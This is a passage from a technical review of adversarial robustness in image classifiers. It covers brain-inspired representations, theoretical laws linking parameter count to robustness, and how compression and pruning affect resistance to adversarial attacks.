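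In *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024) found that a spectrum of this kind can also emerge in networks that learn without labels, using local rules that make units compete. It therefore need not have evolved for robustness.

### Giving networks the brain's spectrum

Recordings cannot show whether the spectrum makes a system robust, so Nassar and colleagues imposed it on artificial networks. They trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that pushed the variance of a layer's nth component towards 1/n, starting from the tenth component, and an extra penalty for variances that fell too slowly. They did not train any of the networks on attacked images.

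In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the 1/n spectrum made both FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack less effective. The layer also had a much higher effective dimension than the same layer in an ordinary network. Higher effective dimension was therefore associated with greater robustness in this network, whereas the redundancy in robust ResNets would suggest the opposite.

Too many dimensions can reduce robustness. In networks with three hidden layers, Nassar and colleagues gave the middle layer the highest possible effective dimension by forcing its components to have equal variances. This made the fully connected network less robust, and imposing the 1/n spectrum on its last hidden layer did not restore its robustness. When they left the middle layer unconstrained, imposing the spectrum on only the last hidden layer still did not help this network, though it did help a convolutional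 one. Imposing the spectrum on all the layers made both kinds of network more robust.

This is better evidence than a comparison of existing networks, because the researchers changed the spectrum directly. But it supports an intermediate number of dimensions rather than redundancy as such. Robustness also doesn't require a 1/n spectrum. Nassar and colleagues trained other networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and these were more robust than the 1/n networks even though their spectra did not follow 1/n. The 1/n networks were also far less robust than the best networks of the time. Some of their gain in robustness may come from gradient masking, since both attacks relied on the gradient.

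### Tolerance to lost units

The dropout study varied dimension by training ten copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0 to 90% in two layers. More dropout produced a steeper spectrum and so fewer effective dimensions, which fits Bereska and colleagues' finding that dropout lowers the number of effective features. Clean accuracy changed fairly little, with all ten networks within ten percentage points of one another.

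The researchers then switched off random units in the trained networks, up to 95% of a layer, and measured accuracy again. Tolerance of this loss improved as dropout during training increased to about 70%, then declined. The network with 70% dropout also matched the human brain scans best, both in its spectrum and in which images it represented as similar.

The experiment damaged the networks but did not test them with adversarial attacks, and dropout trains networks to tolerate exactly this kind of damage. The experiment shows that redundancy among units can help a network keep working after losing units, and that too much redundancy has a drawback. It does not show that the same network would resist changes to an image. Shah and colleagues, for instance, found that dropout did not make networks use more cues.

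Dropout seems to matter a great deal here, but it barely affected the diffused redundancy that Nanda and colleagues measured. The two studies used different architectures and also tested different things. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each set of surviving units to test whether the information was still there. The dropout study left the damaged network as it was, which tests whether the existing connections can still use the information. Dropout may help those connections use the information that survives without increasing how much survives.

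### Noisy neurons

Neurons are noisy, so their responses to the same image vary. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied whether this noise makes recognition more robust. They analysed VOneNets, image classifiers whose first layers simulate primate primary visual cortex, with fixed filters and noise fitted to recordings.

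To see how the networks respond to attacks, the researchers made 50 attacked versions of each of 100 photographs and followed the resulting cloud of 50 points through the layers. The cloud stayed about the same width from layer to layer in an adversarially trained network, but it grew in an ordinary network and in a VOneNet. In a VOneNet, the noise also spreads a single clean image into a wide cloud. For small attacks, the clean and attacked clouds overlapped so much that a linear classifier struggled to tell them apart. Larger attacks pushed the clouds apart, and the network's accuracy fell.

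More noise hides larger attacks, but it also makes different classes overlap. As Dapello and colleagues added more noise to a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy fell steadily, while its accuracy under attack could rise at first and then fall.

They found a similar pattern in a network that recognises spoken words. With noise in a simulated inner ear, it was nearly as robust as an adversarially trained version. Noise can mask gradients, so they averaged eight samples of the gradient at each step of the attack. They also tested the network with the noise switched off, and it was still considerably more robust than one trained without noise. Training with noise had therefore changed the rest of the network, and the gain did not come only from masked gradients.

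Noise also gives the brain a reason for redundancy. Averaging many neurons that carry the same signal cancels much of their independent noise, so an animal with unreliable neurons would need such copies even if it never faced adversarial attacks. Redundancy in the cortex is therefore weak evidence that redundancy protects against adversarial changes, which can affect every copy in the same way.

### Are brain-like networks more robust?

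A larger comparison gives little support to the idea that resembling a brain makes a network robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel attacked 144 image classifiers with AutoAttack in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, presented in October 2025. They compared the results with the classifiers' scores on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a library that measures how well a model matches brain recordings and human behaviour, and how well it handles distorted or unusual images.

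With adversarial changes limited to 0.25/255, the average match to brain recordings explained 9.4% of the variation in robust accuracy. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit, it explained 2.9%, which was not statistically significant. The average match to human behaviour explained 5.7% of the variation at the smaller limit and essentially none at the larger one.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. Robust models tended to respond to textures in a way that was more like the second stage of visual cortex, and to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. They also formed a tight cluster when Hoak and colleagues mapped the models by their scores. But some of the 144 models were adversarially trained, and that shared training could explain both the cluster and the correlations. None of the reported relationships involved redundancy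 or the number of dimensions.

Hoak and colleagues left out all seven VOne models because AutoAttack did not work on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated how robust these models are. Dapello and colleagues averaged gradients and ran tests without noise, which partly addresses this concern, but an attack adapted to the simulated cortex would address it better.

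### Attacking a monkey's neurons

The argument from biology also depends on the primate visual system being more robust than artificial networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that contributes to object recognition, and recorded from 21 sites that could each pick up several nearby neurons.

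Nobody can calculate the gradient of a neuron's response, so the researchers used a model of each site instead:

1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and added an output for each recording site.
2. They used PGD to find small changes to photographs that would most raise or lower each output.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each and recorded the responses.
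4. They retrained the model on these responses and repeated the process on the next day, for six days in all.

They then measured how far the attacks moved each site's response and divided this by the standard deviation of its responses to clean photographs. The same measure works for units in a network, although an attacker can use the true gradient there. On average, attacks moved the units in an ordinary ResNet50 by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units, but the units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

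The figure for the monkey is a lower bound because the model of its neurons was imperfect. With an l2 limit of 1, attacks on the last day moved the responses 2.7 times as far as attacks on the second day, and more days of training might have widened the gap. An image change with an l2 size of 1, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by less than one step out of 255. People who tried to detect changes of this size were right 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

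Slightly larger changes shifted a site's apparent preference. With a limit of about 4 on average, and 2.5 for one site, an altered photograph from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as photographs from its most preferred one. With a limit of 10, the altered photographs drove the sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, although the altered photographs usually didn't look like those categories.

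This counts against the view that brains are robust because each neuron is hard to disturb, but it does not show that the monkey would have mistaken one object for another. Each attack targeted a single site, and a later brain area that pools many sites might cancel most of the effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that either the animal's perception is less robust than people assume, or some unknown process corrects errors across the population of neurons or later in processing. The second explanation would be a case of redundancy that protects against attack, if no single small change could disturb enough of the population at once.

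Earlier attempts to fool primates don't show whether small image changes can do so, because they used l2 changes of roughly 21 to 49. Above about 20, an attacker can paste a different object into the picture. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating their procedure on behaviour, refining the attack after each round based on what the subject reports seeing. If small changes fooled the subject, primate vision would no longer be a good example of robust recognition. If they did not, researchers would have reason to look for the error correction in the population of neurons.

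## Whether robust models must be larger

Neural networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. A theorem from 2021 suggests that some of these extra parameters are needed for robustness. But the theorem is only about the number of parameters, so it doesn't prove that robust systems need redundancy. A network can have many parameters without using any two cues that overlap.

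### The law of robustness

As a rule of thumb, fitting n training examples takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters that fits n examples must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least

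√(nd/p).

A low Lipschitz constant L guarantees robustness. Suppose a model gives cats a score of +1 and dogs a score of −1, and inputs have an l2 length of about 1. If L is 1, an attacker needs a change of length at least 1 to bring a cat's score down to 0. If L is 28, a change of length 0.036 may be enough.

The theorem has four assumptions:

1. **The labels are noisy.** Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters might fit the labels perfectly, and no such bound could hold.
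2. **The model fits the training data below the noise level.** Say 5% of the labels are flipped at random. The best prediction for a cat is then 0.9, and its average squared error is 0.19. A model with a training error clearly below 0.19 must have memorised some of the flips.
3. **The inputs satisfy isoperimetry**, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a smooth function of the inputs is almost always close to its average. The chance that it differs from the average by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
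4. **The weights are not astronomically large**, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Otherwise a single number with enough digits could encode a whole catalogue of functions.

The argument relies mainly on isoperimetry, which limits how likely a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is to differ much from its average. With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most about 10^−170. For L = 28, the formula gives an upper bound above 1, which is no restriction because probabilities never exceed 1.

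The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels, about half of them +1 and half −1. To fit them, the function must output +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. A smooth function stays near its average, so at least one of these outputs is rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters gets many chances, because each setting of its parameters is a different function. With bounded weights, about exp(p) of these functions differ noticeably from one another, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

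exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the law in another form.

The argument covers every setting of the parameters, so it holds for any training method. This includes training a small network to imitate a large one, unless the large one is exponentially large. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p, up to a logarithmic factor.

### What the numbers come to

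The MNIST training set has 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The smallest Lipschitz constant that the law allows, again ignoring constants, depends heavily on which dimension we use:

| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 150 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 million | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| 47 million | 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

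The number of pixels is too high for d. Neighbouring pixels vary together and the corners of a digit image are nearly always black, so the images occupy a set with far fewer dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST. They use a range of 15 to 150, partly because tightly packed data behave as if they had more dimensions. Halving the radius of a sphere, for example, quadruples its effective number of dimensions.

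With this range, a smooth fit requires about 1 million to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compare this with experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), where robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law comes closer to these figures than the rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on new images under l-infinity attacks, while the law concerns training error and l2 distance.

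"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" applies its law to ImageNet and suggests that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when those at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. This assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. But the paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, and multiplying that by 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters. We therefore can't use the law to determine whether existing ImageNet networks are too small until somebody measures the relevant dimension.

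### What the law leaves open

The law implies that a small model must be steep somewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that a large one is smooth. Copying every hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer and halving all the hidden units' outgoing weights roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the network still computes the same function and has the same adversarial examples. A network can therefore reach the required number of parameters through duplication without becoming more robust.

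Bubeck and Sellke do show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit. Their example stores each training input x_i with its label y_i, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and computes

f(x) = sum over i of y_i · g(distance from x to x_i),

where g is 1 at distance 0 and falls smoothly to 0 at distance 1. Points drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere almost certainly all lie more than 1 apart, so each training input gets its own label. The model fits perfectly and stores nothing twice. It is also useless on new inputs, which lie just as far from the stored ones and get a score of 0.

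So the law applies only to models that fit their training data closely enough to memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model. A high Lipschitz constant also doesn't mean that most inputs are vulnerable, because it describes only the function's steepest point. A function can fit the data and still have an extremely small average slope.

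The requirement of d parameters per example also depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any data of bounded size. For MNIST, this bound falls to 1 at 60,000 parameters. They conclude that a moderate excess of parameters may be enough, and note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. That is 20 parameters per image, which the original law would also allow if the images had an effective dimension of 20. The weaker bound doesn't show that small models suffice for any particular data set, and the stronger bound still applies where isoperimetry holds.

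Wu and colleagues argue that their bound is tight because earlier work on two-layer networks reached √(n/p). Bubeck and Sellke describe the same work as requiring nd parameters. The disagreement may come from counting units instead of parameters. Each unit in such a network has about d weights, so √(n/k) for k units is about √(nd/p).

Wu and colleagues also proved that for n examples in d dimensions, the Lipschitz constant cannot fall below the order of n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has, because more examples in a bounded space must lie closer together. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 in 10 dimensions but only 1.01 in 784, so the bound matters mainly when the effective dimension is low.

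Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove one connection. If an attacker can change inputs by an l2 distance of r, a model's squared error on attacked training inputs is at most

(√(clean training error) + L · r)²,

while its expected error on attacked new inputs is at least the noise level. With a noise level of 0.19, a clean training error of 0.04, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training inputs and at least 0.19 on new ones. A smooth model that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust in training than it is. From this gap they derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had. For models with small error under attack, the bound also depends on r. The number of parameters appears in neither bound, so the results don't show whether larger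 networks do better on new data. The proofs cover only squared error, and the paper has no experiments.

### How large a network must be to resist attack

Other theorems address how large a network must be to classify every point within the attacker's reach correctly, with no assumption about noise. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study robust memorization, which requires a network to give the right label to each of N training points and to everything within a certain l2 distance of them. The required network size depends on ρ, the ratio of that distance to half the smallest gap between two points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest such points touch.

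Ordinary memorization takes about √N parameters, far fewer than the rule of thumb, because a network can encode many labels in a few very precise weights. Kim and colleagues prove that robust memorization needs no more parameters than this if ρ is below 1/(5N√d). For a data set the size of MNIST, that threshold is about one ten-millionth, too small to matter in practice. Above it, the number of parameters needed rises with ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a data set of that size needs between 150,000 and 2.3 billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower figure comes mostly from a proof that the first layer can need at least ρ² · d units when there are more training points than dimensions.

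A data set with one "dog" at the origin and a "cat" at distance 1 along each of the d axes shows why. The smallest gap is 1, so the protected distance is ρ/2. The output of a first layer with m units depends on at most m independent directions of the input. If the part of an axis that the layer can detect is shorter than ρ, an attacker can move the dog and that axis's cat, each by less than ρ/2, until the layer gives the same output for both. So each of the d axes needs a detectable part of length at least ρ. The squares of these lengths add up to at most m, so m must be at least ρ² · d. With d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, the layer needs at least 196 units.

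Copies of existing units don't help here because they add no new directions. The argument therefore supports a higher-dimensional first layer, but not redundancy. It also supports the second premise, that robust representations look inefficient, if efficiency means using few dimensions.

Robustness on new data can require far more parameters than robustness on the training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, show that when the classes are well separated, about Nd parameters are enough for perfect robust accuracy on N training points, where d is the input dimension. For new points, the number needed can grow exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly on clean data.

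One example places points on a grid in every coordinate except the last, which is slightly above one half for one class and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier that checks the last coordinate is always right, but a tiny change to that coordinate defeats it. A robust classifier has to recognise each point from its place in the grid, where the labels follow no pattern. With five positions per grid coordinate, it must store roughly 2 million arbitrary labels if there are ten coordinates in total, and roughly 19 trillion if there are twenty.

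Real classes don't assign labels arbitrarily, so photographs may be much easier to classify robustly than this worst case. Li and colleagues also prove that if the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the necessary size depends mainly on k instead of d, though it can still grow exponentially with k. In their example, the classifier needs the extra size to represent a complicated rule. It uses the point's position in the grid instead of one fragile cue, with no backup for either.

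### Larger networks in practice

Mądry and colleagues explained the need for capacity geometrically. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the squares that an l-infinity attacker can reach around them, in which case a robust boundary has to bend. They started with a small MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but when trained against PGD with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, they gave every image the same label. The loss on attacked images fell as capacity increased.

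Size helps less reliably without adversarial training. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) used standard training on 26 small networks with roughly 10,000 to 1 million parameters each. Accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, rose with size and then levelled off, and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The trend weakened when Borji adjusted for the larger networks' higher clean accuracy.

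For adversarially trained networks, Bartoldson and colleagues measured the separate effects of model size and data. On CIFAR-10, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, they fitted a formula for the loss (which mixes clean and attacked performance):

loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E.

Adding parameters shrinks only the first term, and adding images shrinks only the second. E remains no matter how many parameters and images are added, and it depends partly on the quality of the synthetic training images. When those images are good, the best use of extra computation is to increase the number of parameters and the number of images at about the same rate.

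A network can be too large for the computation available to train it. One with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation. The smaller network trained on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

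These networks also have far fewer than nd parameters. The largest scaling run used 316 million parameters and 100 million images with 3,072 values each, so nd was about a thousand times the number of parameters. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, because the network saw nearly every image only once and probably had little chance to memorise noise in the labels. But the law therefore doesn't explain why larger networks did better in these experiments.

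*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a wider range of models, 36 of them, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were random changes, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and shifts in style. A tenfold increase in model size lowered their success rate by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on much larger collections. The results are good evidence that size helps with unusual images, but weak evidence about adversarial examples, because none of the attacks searched for the worst permitted change. They also don't cover language models.

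### More parameters without more cues

A robust model may need extra parameters to detect a single cue. In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, the only robust cue is the line's direction, which no linear classifier can detect. A robust classifier for these images must therefore be more complex than a linear one, even though it relies on only one cue.

A robust classifier can also be smaller than a fragile one. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the fragile classifier has about 10,000 nonzero weights, while the robust classifier needs only one. The law of robustness covers only classifiers that fit the data below their noise level, so it doesn't apply to the robust classifier, which gets 5% of the examples wrong.

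The argument that robust models must be larger therefore supports the second premise in a limited sense, since a robust model can look wasteful beside the smallest one that fits the same data. It doesn't support the first premise, that robust recognition needs several overlapping cues. However, Bereska and colleagues found extra features in wide, adversarially trained networks, which suggests that networks may use spare capacity for additional cues. To test this, researchers would have to vary a network's size, identify which cues it uses at each size, and attack those cues separately and together.

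## Whether pressure for efficiency works against robustness

The third premise is that rewarding a network for economy removes cues it needs. Having too few parameters may also make a network fragile, but that is a separate claim. Engineers can encourage economy by penalising large weights, giving layers fewer dimensions, deleting weights or whole units, storing weights with fewer bits, training small models to imitate large ones, or limiting how much a network retains about its input. These pressures act on different things, and some reduce robustness while others do little harm or even help.

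### Weights concentrated in a few directions

The most detailed study of the question comes from Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They define compressibility for any list of numbers θ. Keep the k largest, set the rest to zero, and call the result θ_k. The list is compressible if the discarded part is a small share of the whole:

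size of (θ − θ_k) / size of θ ≤ ε.

With size measured as the sum of absolute values, keeping the two largest numbers from (10, 2, 1, 1) discards 2 out of a total of 14, so ε is about 0.14. The list (6, 6, 1, 1) has the same ε, but its two largest numbers are equal. The spread β measures this difference as 1 minus the ratio of the smallest kept number to the largest, which is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

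Barsbey and colleagues apply the definition to two lists for each layer. The first contains the sum of the absolute values of each unit's input weights. If a few units have nearly all the weight, engineers can delete the others. The second contains the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few singular values dominate, a low-rank matrix can replace the original. The largest singular value, also called the operator norm, is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

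The overall size of a matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If the norm is 1, a matrix with 100 equal singular values has 0.1 for each, while a matrix with only four has 0.5 for each. The second matrix is much easier to compress, but an attacker who aims at one of its four directions gets five times the effect possible with the first. Unequal singular values make this worse. With one singular value of 0.9 and three of 0.25, the norm is about the same, but an attacker who aims at the largest gets nine times the effect.

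For a layer of width h, the general bound is

largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · Frobenius norm.

The upper bound gives exactly 0.1 for the 100 equal values. It gives 2.5 for the four equal values in a layer of width 100, which is uninformative because the largest singular value can never exceed the Frobenius norm of 1. An upper bound also can't prove that a compressible layer is sensitive. Barsbey and colleagues' lower bound, √((1 − hε²)/k) times the Frobenius norm, is better for this and gives the right answer in both cases.

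They limit how much an attack can raise the loss of a whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers and correcting for how well the strong directions of one layer feed into those of the next. They tested this limit on networks with two hidden layers that sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, varying the rank of the layers. The predicted gap between attacked and clean loss was about ten times too large, but its correlation with the measured gap was 0.947.

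A large singular value helps the attacker only if it amplifies the attack more than the image. Both matrices above turn an image of length 1, spread evenly over the 100 directions, into an output of length 0.1, because the second matrix discards 96 directions but amplifies the other four more than the first does. An attack along one of those four directions comes out five times longer than with the first matrix, and so five times stronger relative to the image. But if the image lies within those four directions, the second matrix scales it by the same factor as the attack, and compression does no harm. Whether a compressed layer is fragile therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

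### What sparsity penalties did to trained networks

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, penalizing the sum of the layer's singular values. They held the Frobenius norm fixed, so training could lower the penalty only by concentrating the weights in fewer directions, not by shrinking them. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks aligned more closely with the layer's strongest directions and caused larger changes in its activations relative to those for the clean image. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 with this penalty, a gradient attack on one image had settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack using only the network's output scores also found that direction, but needed about 200 steps.

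In larger networks they used two methods that need less computation. Group lasso penalises the length of each unit's weight vector, which pushes some units' weights close to zero, while low-rank layers limit the number of directions by design. Both methods reduced robust accuracy in fully connected networks and in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The pattern was the same under AutoAttack and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking in the ordinary networks is unlikely to explain the result.

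Group lasso had a similar effect on two fine-tuned transformers, a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on photographs of house numbers. The attacks used a quarter of the usual l-infinity limit.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, under attack | Swin, clean | Swin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
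| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin's clean accuracy barely changed, but its robust accuracy fell by more than three quarters, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would have concluded that the penalty was harmless. The researchers also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on captioned photographs with the same kind of penalty. It became less robust at classifying ImageNet photographs, a task it was not specifically trained for.

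Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but those with stronger penalties still lagged by about the same relative margin. Networks with stronger penalties were also less robust on a new task, when Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100, froze them and added new classifiers for CIFAR-10.

Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single changes that fool a network on many different images. This fits the theory, because an attacker can exploit a direction that a layer always amplifies, whatever the image shows. Networks with larger weights overall were more vulnerable to changes tailored to a single image, but not to universal ones.

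These experiments mostly compare networks before pruning, which leaves open what happens afterward. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned adversarially trained ResNet18s, the compressible network never matched the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary one, on clean or attacked images. But as they deleted more filters, the ordinary network lost accuracy much faster, and the compressible one was then the more accurate of the two. The penalty therefore reduces robustness at first, but it helps if the network has to become much smaller.

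Some of the loss of robustness is avoidable. Pruned networks did better when the researchers kept the strongest filters in each layer closer to equal in size and removed a similar share of weight, rather than a similar number of filters, from every layer. They also found that two existing robust pruning methods kept operator norms lower than ordinary pruning did, although neither was designed to.

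### Spreading weight is not duplicating cues

The more robust networks in these results spread their weight over more directions, which is close to the opposite of making copies, so the results are not good evidence for redundancy. A layer of 100 units, each with weights of length 0.1, has a Frobenius norm of 1. If the units respond to 100 directions at right angles, every singular value is 0.1. If all the units are copies, the layer responds to only one direction, and its single nonzero singular value is 1, the highest possible for weights of that size. The networks that Li and colleagues found to average their features are close to the second case, because nearly all their units are copies responding to one of two directions. The same arithmetic makes it harder to credit the near-duplicate feature maps in adversarially trained networks for those networks' robustness.

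Neither arrangement determines how many cues a network uses. A single unit that pools nine equal cues has only one singular value, although it depends on all nine. A layer with 100 equal singular values can pass 100 independent measurements to a classifier that ignores 99 of them. Barsbey and colleagues did not test which cues their networks used before and after the penalties. Their results support the economy argument's conclusion that some kinds of efficiency reduce robustness, but not its explanation that efficient training removes overlapping cues. Simplicity bias, in which a network relies on the simplest cue and never learns the others, can occur without an efficiency penalty.

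### Weight decay and learning rate

Almost everyone trains networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of weight decay and no bottleneck layer. They estimated effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They also measured how closely an attack's effects on the class scores followed the overlaps between the class directions, as they had for networks with a bottleneck.

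| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between attack effects and overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The layer had 384 dimensions available, so weight decay alone left most of them nearly unused. The largest jump in the correlation comes between 10 and 9 dimensions. Ten classes can have directions at right angles in ten dimensions but not in nine, so the jump is roughly where superposition of the classes should become unavoidable. But the measure of dimension is too rough to support strong conclusions from the exact number.

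As with the bottleneck networks, the correlation describes the structure of attacks, not how often they succeed. Weight decay also shrinks the weights, which lowers the bound on sensitivity even as concentration raises it. Smaller weights alone don't protect a network, though. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every weight in a layer halves all the class scores, so the same attacks still work. The experiment shows that a standard setting can unintentionally compress a network's representation, but a separate measurement would be needed to show that this lowers robust accuracy.

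The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can make a network compressible too. In one experiment by Barsbey and colleagues, raising the learning rate initially improved robustness to l-infinity attacks, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the weights began to concentrate in a few units.

Higher learning rates can improve a different kind of robustness. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks both more compressible and less dependent on spurious correlations, such as the link between cows and grass. They attribute this partly to these networks' confident errors on training examples that break the pattern. The result doesn't bear on adversarial examples.

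### Deleting single connections

Pruning can remove whole units, as above, or individual connections anywhere in the network. The two methods affect l-infinity attacks differently, even when they leave the same number of weights. A layer with 100 inputs, 100 units and 10,000 equal weights of 0.01 has a Frobenius norm of 1. Keeping only 400 of those weights and enlarging them to 0.05 leaves the norm unchanged.

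| Remaining weights | Largest change in any unit when each input moves by ε |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | ε |
| 400, all in four units | 5ε |
| 400, four in each unit | 0.2ε |

The last two layers are equally sparse, but one is 25 times as sensitive as the other. As before, the effect on robustness also depends on the signal. If the deleted inputs were as informative as the others, the unit loses signal in the same proportion. Deleting them helps only if they were weaker than the attack, as in the rule from Dobriban and colleagues. Barsbey and colleagues found that penalizing individual weights could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few units under l-infinity attacks, but not the harm from low rank under l2 attacks.

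This distinction helps make sense of *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which seems to contradict the results on compressibility. Guo, Zhang and colleagues pruned their models by repeatedly deleting the smallest weights and retraining. In linear classifiers of handwritten digits, this improved accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but the l2 change needed to cause a mistake stayed about the same or shrank slightly. In networks with hidden layers, including two designs for CIFAR-10, moderate pruning increased robustness to both kinds of attack.

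Too much pruning reversed the gain in robustness, sometimes before clean accuracy fell. A digit classifier with 99% of its weights removed was 67.9% accurate under an l-infinity attack, compared with 78.9% for the original, and the l2 change needed to fool it fell from 2.72 to 1.74. Sparse activity also helped only up to a point. When Guo and colleagues penalised activations in another digit classifier, the share of inactive units in its last hidden layer rose from 45% to 76%, and accuracy under attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. With 95% of the units inactive, accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%, although clean accuracy had changed by less than a percentage point.

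All of these tests used older attacks. The l-infinity attacks took only one gradient step, sometimes after a random step, and sparse activity can leave an attacker with few useful gradients. Guo and colleagues also prove that deleting weights at random lowers an upper bound on a network's sensitivity. But the deletions can also shrink the gap between the class scores, which the theorem leaves out. Their results are a reason to doubt that sparsity always hurts robustness, but weaker evidence that it helps.

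In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence on heavy pruning. They gave every connection an importance score and used attacked images to learn which connections the network could do without, rather than deleting the smallest weights. They then trained the remaining weights further. The table shows results for a VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

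| Connections removed | Learned pruning | Smallest weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% / 51.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
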